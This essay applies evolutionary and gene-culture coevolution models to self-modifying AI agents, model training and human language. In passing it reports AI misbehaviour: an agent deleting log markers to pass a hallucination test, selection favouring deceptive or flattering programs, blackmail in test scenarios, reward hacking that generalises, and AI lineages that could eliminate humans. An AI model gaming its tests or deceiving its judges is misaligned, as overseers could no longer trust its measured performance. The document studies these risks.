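Agents that revise skill files or memories before passing them on fit this model well, except that their revisions may not improve what they pass on. The agents that repeatedly rewrote their lessons about puzzles, for example, made them worse while trying to improve them. Guided variation moves a population towards whatever the revisers' learning favours, which may differ from what the revisers intend.

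### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that edits its own code combines directed variation, inheritance of acquired traits and selection. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one such system. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and, in each round, selects some of them as parents. Each parent produces a new agent by adding a suggested feature to its own code. These features change the software around a language model, such as its prompts, workflow and tools.

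The variation is directed, because the parent tries to build something useful. The new agent also inherits every change that its ancestors made to themselves. But a selection procedure that the agents cannot edit still determines which of them become parents. The archive grows into a tree with many branches, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), so the search can follow several lines of design at once instead of always building on the newest agent.

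Directed change still produced an unwanted result in one case. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a descendant that got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, meaning claims to have used a tool that it had not used. It did so by removing the log markers the test relied on, without fixing the problem. Evidently, an agent can be skilled at changing its own code and still make the wrong change if the test it is trying to pass rewards that change.

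### Harris's tree of designs

Harris gives this kind of evolution a mathematical form. Let y be the amount of computing resources devoted to a program, f the factor by which people multiply the resources for its descendants, and Q(m → n) the probability that program m designs program n. Then:

next y of n = sum over all m of Q(m → n) × f of m × current y of m

The possible designs form a tree that runs in one direction, because a program that redesigns itself thoroughly is very unlikely to return to an earlier version. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle into a stable mixture of types. A population in Harris's tree cannot, because every generation consists of new programs.

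A program's immediate success can be a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose programs A and B start with equal resources. In the first generation, people triple the resources of A's line, while B's line keeps what it has. After that, all of A's descendants have a fitness of 1.5, and all of B's have a fitness of 2. A's line has three times the resources of B's after one generation, but B's line overtakes A's in the fifth generation, and after twenty generations A's line has about 1% of the total. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which here is 1.5 for A and 2 for B.

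A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. Selection therefore gradually removes branches that have lost their ancestors' potential, even if they are currently thriving. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a related idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports that the machine guides its search by a measure of a whole clade's productivity, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants.

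Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. Selection can act only on designs that exist, so if each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have no alternative to fund. A self-designing system might also have to pass through several worse versions to reach a much better one.

Harris then asks what would guarantee improvement. If every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor that is no worse than itself, long-run growth cannot fall below η times the best reachable fitness. This guarantee is weak, because if η is 0.1, the floor is only a tenth of the best reachable fitness. A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and whose only descendants are copies of itself. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, the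 population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value.

The proof compares growth rates. For any level slightly below the highest reachable fitness, locked copies above that level multiply their resources by a factor greater than that level in every generation. All other programs together grow more slowly, because any unlocked program above the level loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over. This argument fails if fitness has no upper limit, and large numbers of useless programs can then keep appearing alongside ever fitter ones.

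Because developers can copy weights exactly, they could approximate locking by storing old versions and continuing to run those that perform best. The theorem also assumes that a program's fitness never changes, but a stored model may lose its value when customers want something new or attackers learn its weaknesses.

### When apparent merit earns resources

Reaching maximum fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge them. Harris assumes that programs design the two parts of their successors independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum fitness from both capability and deception.

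If capability can contribute at most 8 points and deception at most 2, the highest possible total is 10. A population of fully capable, honest programs would average 8, but selection would still favour programs that added some deception. The average would reach 10 only if every program had the maximum of both.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. A more honest program could have the higher total if deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if judges often caught the deception and withdrew resources. Still, the model shows that selecting for capability doesn't protect against deception when deception also raises a program's total.

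Harris tentatively suggests allocating resources according to automated tests of well-defined tasks, because these tests have no judge for a program to charm. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The agent that deleted its log markers did this, so automation may replace one kind of misleading performance with another. Automated tests could also leave out values that are hard to test automatically, such as tact or respect for a user's wishes.

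### How fast learning and search change a population

Harris asks where evolution by design leads. Lo and Zhao ask how fast it gets there. They use the model of lineages from *Alignment by Socialization*, in which all copies face the same situation and only those that take the rewarded action leave successors. If the environment rewards one action with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies that take that action, f, equals p. Subtracting the growth rate at any other f from this maximum gives the growth that the lineage loses per generation:

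loss = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p. For small errors, it grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error about quadruples the loss.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting. In their numerical case, p suddenly rises from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best f of 0.60, and the rest still have an f of 0.40. The loss for the majority is 0.6·log(1.5) + 0.4·log(0.667), or 0.081, so the rare lineage has an advantage of about 8% per generation.

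Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population changes only as the rare lineage multiplies. Under Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result. Its f rises from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438. Under agent-directed evolution, an agent first generates one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before. If the first generation has only one variant and it closes 30% of the gap, f rises from 0.40 to 0.46, and learning then raises it to 0.474. The loss falls from 0.081 to 0.032 in that generation, whereas learning alone would lower it to 0.065.

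The table shows the average number of generations that each process took in 200,000 simulations.

| Share of the initial loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian selection is slow here mostly because the good behaviour is rare at first. If nobody had it at the start, selection alone could never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation. Learners can acquire the behaviour even if no minority already has it.

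Learning is not always faster, however. When it closed only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to remove 99% of the loss, longer than the Darwinian population took. Slow learning slightly improved the majority, which reduced the rare lineage's advantage and so weakened selection before learning had removed much of the loss.

Extra variants help less and less, since none can close more than half of the gap. An agent that uses resources on each variant should therefore limit how many it tries, and should often try fewer on harder problems, where each attempt achieves little. When a variant took a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, the best number was five if a variant could close up to half of the gap and three if it could close up to a fifth. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in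 mathematics as an example of searching for a fast result with less regard for the resources used.

Learning and search have a large advantage partly because, in the model, every lesson and variant moves towards the right behaviour and the evaluator always recognises the best variant. These assumptions may be nearly true for a mathematical proof that software can check, but for a value such as candour, developers may disagree about which of two variants is better.

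### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with the wrong target. Learning and search then move the agent towards that target as quickly as they would towards the right one. Its measured performance keeps improving, and more variants only bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

To extend their case, suppose that the true optimum is 0.60 but the evaluator's target is 0.80. The agent starts at 0.40, so its real performance improves until the agent reaches 0.60 and then declines. At 0.80 the loss is 0.105, compared with 0.081 at the start. With learning alone, the agent takes nearly 30 generations to become worse off than when it began. With one variant per generation, it typically takes seven or eight. A developer who checked real results only in the early generations would see an improvement and might conclude that the evaluator was sound.

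Natural selection can correct the error if resources depend on real results and some lineage has kept the right behaviour. In this illustration, a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 would need about 90 generations to catch up with one that is already at 0.80. If the target were only slightly wrong, at 0.62, the correct lineage would need about 11,000 generations, because its advantage would be much smaller. Minor errors in a test could therefore persist longest, though they would do less harm per generation.

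This correction disappears if no independent lineage survives. A company that trains all its models with the same evaluator and retires the old ones may have no system left that behaves correctly. Keeping some systems developed without that evaluator would preserve an alternative, although people would still have to judge the systems by results the evaluator does not control.

### Does design make Darwinian models useless?

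Because developers design AI systems deliberately, models that assume small, random and reversible changes are a poor basis for predicting how fast those systems will change or whether they will settle into a stable state. In the Price equation, deliberate improvement belongs to the transmission term, which may be much larger than the selection term when a developer redesigns every system at once. Mesoudi warns against treating the transmission term as a pure measure of transformation, because changes in the environment can affect it too.

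A change can be directed with respect to one trait and blind with respect to another. Suppose that a developer produces ten new designs to improve programming ability, and all ten succeed. Three of them also flatter users, although no earlier model did and nobody wanted it. If users' ratings lead the developer to build two successors from each flattering design and one from each of the others, 6 of the 13 successors flatter users. Design improved the programming and accidentally produced the first flattering models, but selection raised their share from 30% to 46%. Someone who knew only what the developer intended could not have predicted that flattery would appear or that it would spread.

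Gabora's objection that cultural fitness has no objective measure is also weaker here, since a company can record how much computing power it gives to each model and which models it builds on. To measure how much selection contributes, it would also have to record rejected designs. The difference between the old models and all the new candidates measures what design changed, intentionally or not. The difference between all the candidates and those the company builds on, weighted by how many successors each has, measures selection. If the second difference were consistently close to zero for the traits that matter, the critics would be right that the designers' work explains nearly everything.

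## Coevolution of model weights and human culture

Developers train AI models largely on what people have written, and people now read and repeat much of what the models write. A change in the models can therefore change human culture, and with it the text that later models learn from. Biologists have studied a similar two-way process between culture and genes.

### Dairying and the digestion of milk

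According to dual inheritance theory, people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn from, and each kind of inheritance affects what succeeds in the other. Dairying is the standard example. Most people, like other mammals, stop producing much lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after early childhood, but some carry genetic variants that keep production going for life. These variants were of little use until people began to keep animals for milk. In dairying populations, adults who could digest fresh milk tended to leave more descendants, and over thousands of years the variants became common in northern Europe and among several herding peoples in Africa and the Middle East. Dairying also became more worthwhile as more adults could drink milk.

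Culture did not have to wait for the genes. People without the variant could make cheese or yoghurt, which contain less milk sugar.

The proposed parallel treats a model's weights as the genes. Training on data from human culture produces the weights, which shape what the model writes, and that writing changes the culture that the next training data come from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the same loop in recommender systems, whose suggestions shape users' later interests and therefore the data for the next version.

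The parallel with gene-culture coevolution is imperfect. Dairying changed the gene pool only by affecting who had more children, whereas training writes culture directly into the weights. In terms of the Price equation, the first is selection and the second is mostly transmission. A model's weights also store much of the culture it learned from, while the lactase variant encodes no knowledge of dairying. Developers change weights deliberately and release them in discrete versions, each of which may reach millions of people within days. Finally, genes change so slowly that researchers can often treat them as fixed when studying cultural change. Weights can change as fast as culture does, so researchers can't treat either as fixed when studying the other.

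### A toy model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration. Let c be the average strength of some trait in human culture, such as a preference for blunt honesty, on a scale from 0 to 1. The current AI model has the trait at strength m, which depends partly on culture and partly on the strength d that developers aim for:

m = a·c + (1 − a)d

In each round, culture moves towards the AI model at a rate s. It also moves at a rate h towards k, the strength that people would reach through their own experience and argument:

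c′ = c + s(m − c) + h(k − c)

Culture stops changing when the two pulls cancel:

c = (s·m + h·k)/(s + h)

Suppose that a is 0.9, d is 1, k is 0, and s equals h. Then m settles at 0.18 and c at 0.09, so the developers have moved culture only 9% of the way to their target. Substituting the first equation into the last shows why:

c = [s(1 − a)d + h·k]/[s(1 − a) + h]

The developers' own influence on culture is s(1 − a), which in this case is a tenth of the AI model's total influence. The rest only reflects people's existing views back to them.

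The result changes greatly if people's independent influence weakens. If h falls to a tenth of s, culture settles at 0.5. If h is zero, both culture and the model converge to 1, even though the developers' target has a weight of only 10% in each new model. With s at 0.1, the remaining gap in culture shrinks by only 1% per round, so it takes about 69 rounds to halve.

### What people learn from models: skill

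Professional Go players began to make better decisions after AlphaGo, but a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a better comparison by Shin and colleagues. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free program their peers were training with, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service may have limited the army players' practice in other ways, but the timing also suggests that players learned from the program. According to the same summary, players' decisions began to improve when a free program came out in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

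*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* cites work on Go openings in which the changes players learned from AI seem subtler and less "alien" when compared with the game's longer history. It also reports that chess grandmasters could apply ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing a few examples, but it describes games as a rare case of machines reshaping how people solve problems.

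Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, asked whether people pass on solutions they learn from an algorithm. In chains of participants solving a planning task, they included an algorithm whose biases complemented those of people. People copied the algorithm's better solution only briefly, and the advantage was soon lost further along the chain. Unlike the participants in these chains, Go players have games with a clear winner and can consult the program again, so a good move does not need to survive a long series of human copies.

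### What people learn from models: words

Chatbots use certain words, such as "delve", more often than people do, which makes their influence on human language unusually easy to trace. Written text is poor evidence of this influence because a chatbot may have written it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024, since revised with data up to April 2026) therefore analyses unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes.

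For each word, Yakura and colleagues built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 rose, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. When they repeated the analysis with invented release dates well before the real one, the effect disappeared.

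Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with chatbots, 14 became more common after 2022, five of them significantly, while the words' synonyms showed no overall change. Two of the 20, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly rarer. Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause, and some of the increases may have causes other than chatbots' influence. Use of "align" rose by 37%, for example, perhaps because technology podcasts now discuss AI alignment.

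Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment took a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

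Outside the laboratory, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to about 15% below the comparison after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their comparisons. People may resist a machine's influence once they recognise it, which would appear in the toy model as an increase in h.

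### What people learn from models: values

The results for words are weak evidence about values, because using a new word takes almost no effort and rarely conflicts with a person's other beliefs, while adopting a value can require sacrifices and contradict other commitments. Yakura and colleagues ask which "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread by the same route, but they measured only vocabulary. Anderson and colleagues compare their findings with the concern that models could shape moral beliefs, but they have no data on such beliefs either.

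Some evidence suggests that AI influences more than vocabulary. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, cites work from 2023 in which AI communication partners affected people's social relationships as well as their language. Yakura and colleagues contrast documented cases of persuasion by AI with the unnoticed influence in their own study. But an opinion that changes during one conversation may change back, and may never affect what the person does. The users who helped spread the Spiral Personas seem to have acquired strong convictions about AI through their chatbots, but people inclined to believe a chatbot is sentient may also be the most likely to talk to one at length.

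A good test would randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one value, such as how much they stress loyalty over fairness. Researchers would measure how participants treated other people before the conversations and again months afterward. Random assignment would prevent participants from choosing chatbots that already agree with them.

### How texts about AI affect later models

Human culture also shapes model weights. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) raises the possibility that texts predicting bad conduct by AI systems could help cause it. A model trained on many such texts might learn that AI assistants behave badly, and then do so itself when acting as one.

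Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. For two of the models, they filled about 1% of the data with synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, that depicted AI systems acting either well or badly in difficult situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

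| Training data | Questions whose scenarios the added documents covered | Questions on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The large effect of the positive documents is convincing because it extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The evidence that negative documents do harm is weaker. They made no difference to the second set of questions, and the misalignment rates of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% that random answers would produce.

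The second row is the most relevant to the influence of culture because it concerns text that people had already put on the web. Removing this text lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. The filter blocked both general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so it is unclear which removal caused the drop.

Post-training weakened these differences without removing them. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on negative documents also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to correct. The effect of culture on a model can therefore depend on what developers do later.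 The constant a in the toy model does not account for this. Its value also cannot be inferred from the share of documents, since 1% of the data had such a large effect.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and each version was trained only once. Anthropic has reported a similar effect in much larger models that act in simulated workplaces. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of blackmail in a test that gave the model an opportunity for it fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

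Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mostly from science fiction, which the model fell back on where its safety training had gaps. As support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show that science fiction was the source. The success of the new stories doesn't show it either, because they could have worked even if the misconduct had another cause.

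Texts can also change what a model infers from its own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in other ways. This wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. Tice and colleagues found that their positive documents did not stop the effects of narrow bad training from spreading in a similar way, so general stories about good AI systems may not be enough to prevent this.

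These results are not a reason for people to stop writing warnings about misaligned AI. Adding positive documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of the added documents described an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

### Attempts to follow the whole loop

None of these studies follows a trait from a model into human culture and back into a later model. Sahoo offers an anecdote that comes closer. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their texts were likely to enter later training data. Researchers could readily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly.

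However, a model that can imitate Sydney on request may only have learned about the character, as it has learned about Hamlet. To show that the trait had returned, researchers would have to find it in later models without prompting for it, and show that it became rarer when they removed texts about Sydney from the training data. The case is also weak evidence of coevolution on the human side, because the journalists described Sydney's behaviour without adopting it.

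The history of "delve" suggests another way that human culture can affect models. The models' use of the word affected human speech, people noticed, and when editing text, OpenAI's later models used it less than human writers do. If public reaction prompted that change, culture affected the models by changing the developers' target, d, which required no new training data. Yakura and colleagues think it plausible that the company reacted this way.

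A full measurement would have to separate the influence of human culture from that of text written by models. If a developer trains on web pages that an earlier model wrote, a trait can pass from model to model without any person adopting it. Researchers could instead collect unscripted speech from people who had used a particular chatbot and from similar people who had not, train one model on each collection, and compare the two models. They would need to track a trait that was rare beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports that large groups of people without contact often invent similar categories, so a resemblance between people and a later model may have a common cause.

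The same article points out that AI is now used to measure culture and also changes it. A language model trained on texts from before a crisis could forecast what political partisans would argue during it. Such forecasts should become less reliable as the output of language models becomes part of the debate.

### The worry that culture stops serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace the human work that each depends on. Sahoo develops the argument about culture. In the past, practices that badly harmed people tended to disappear because they undermined the communities that sustained them. This weak safeguard depended on people being the ones who produced culture, chose among its products and discussed it with one another. AI systems now do some of this by writing stories and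 songs, recommending what people see, and acting as companions, therapists and debating partners.

Sahoo uses the term "memetic capture" for an outcome in which culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise this. They might fail to recognise it because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. Unlike losing a job, a slow change in one's tastes and ideals may not feel like a loss.

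The toy model can include this if k, the level that people would reach on their own, slowly follows culture. Culture then always ends at the developers' target, however large h is, because the target is the only thing in the model that stays fixed. With a at 0.9, s and h both at 0.1, and k closing 1% of its gap to culture per round, the remaining distance to the target would halve only about every 800 rounds. So Sahoo's concern is sound in principle, but at these rates many other things would change before culture got close to the target.

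Sahoo's argument is open to doubt because the paper presents no new data and supports a sweeping claim about the political effects of social media with a single source from 2014. Its definition of capture also makes capture hard to disprove, because contentment could count as a symptom. Sahoo proposes an index of the human share in making, selecting and discussing culture, and of the diversity of what AI systems produce. This would measure how much people take part, but a culture could still serve people well if they made less of its music.

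People also have interests that culture did not create and cannot easily change, such as avoiding pain, hunger and the loss of their children, and these interests keep part of k in place. People's declining use of "delve" shows that they can turn against a machine's influence within two years, at least when it is visible. Developers also compete for users, who can reject a model they dislike.

A better reason for concern is that millions of people talk to the same few models, which Yakura and colleagues compare to early broadcasting. In their simulation of a social network, one committed source at a hub spread its preferred word much further than an equally committed ordinary speaker did, and reached people who had no direct contact with it. If all the widely used models share a bias, users can't avoid it by switching between them.

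### A model of coexistence

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask the more basic question of whether selection would favour AI systems that benefit people at all. They return to lineages whose copies succeed or fail together. Each copy either spends some of its resources on helping people or uses them all to multiply. Helping leaves fewer resources for multiplying, so selection would eliminate it if people's gratitude benefited all lineages equally.

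It can survive because copies that share weights and infrastructure can fail together. If people then preferentially restore the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation and q the share of its resources that a helpful copy gives up. People restore a helpful copy with probability t and a selfish one with probability 1 − t. Let R be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the human capacity to restore it. The share of copies that help in the fastest-growing lineage is then:

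f = p/q − (1 − p)(1 − t + R)/(2t − 1)

The formula applies when t is above one half, and results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. Suppose p is 2% and q is 10%. If people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot restore itself, 20% of its copies help. If t is 95%, the share falls to about 15%. It falls to about 4% if the lineage also has a tenth of the human capacity to restore it. When t is below about 86%, no copies help, even if the lineage depends entirely on people.

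A lineage of AI systems may harm people on balance even if some of its copies are helpful. If a selfish copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, a lineage in which 20% of copies help does net harm, and that harm grows as AI systems become more numerous. Lo and Zhao find that AI systems that can grow without human help could eventually eliminate the human population. If the AI systems cannot restore themselves, a decline in the human population also weakens them, and under the model's assumptions they never drive it to zero.

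People can get a better result by rewarding helpful copies in normal times as well. If a helpful copy can expect to gain at least as much in extra reward as it loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. But someone has to check which copies deserve the reward. Checking takes effort and benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others, and selection can eliminate both the checkers and the helpfulness they sustained.

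The model describes how populations grow, and its parameters are not estimates of real-world values. It also treats t as how accurately people recognise behaviour that benefits them. If conversations with AI systems change what people regard as a benefit, t could fall even though people check as carefully as before.
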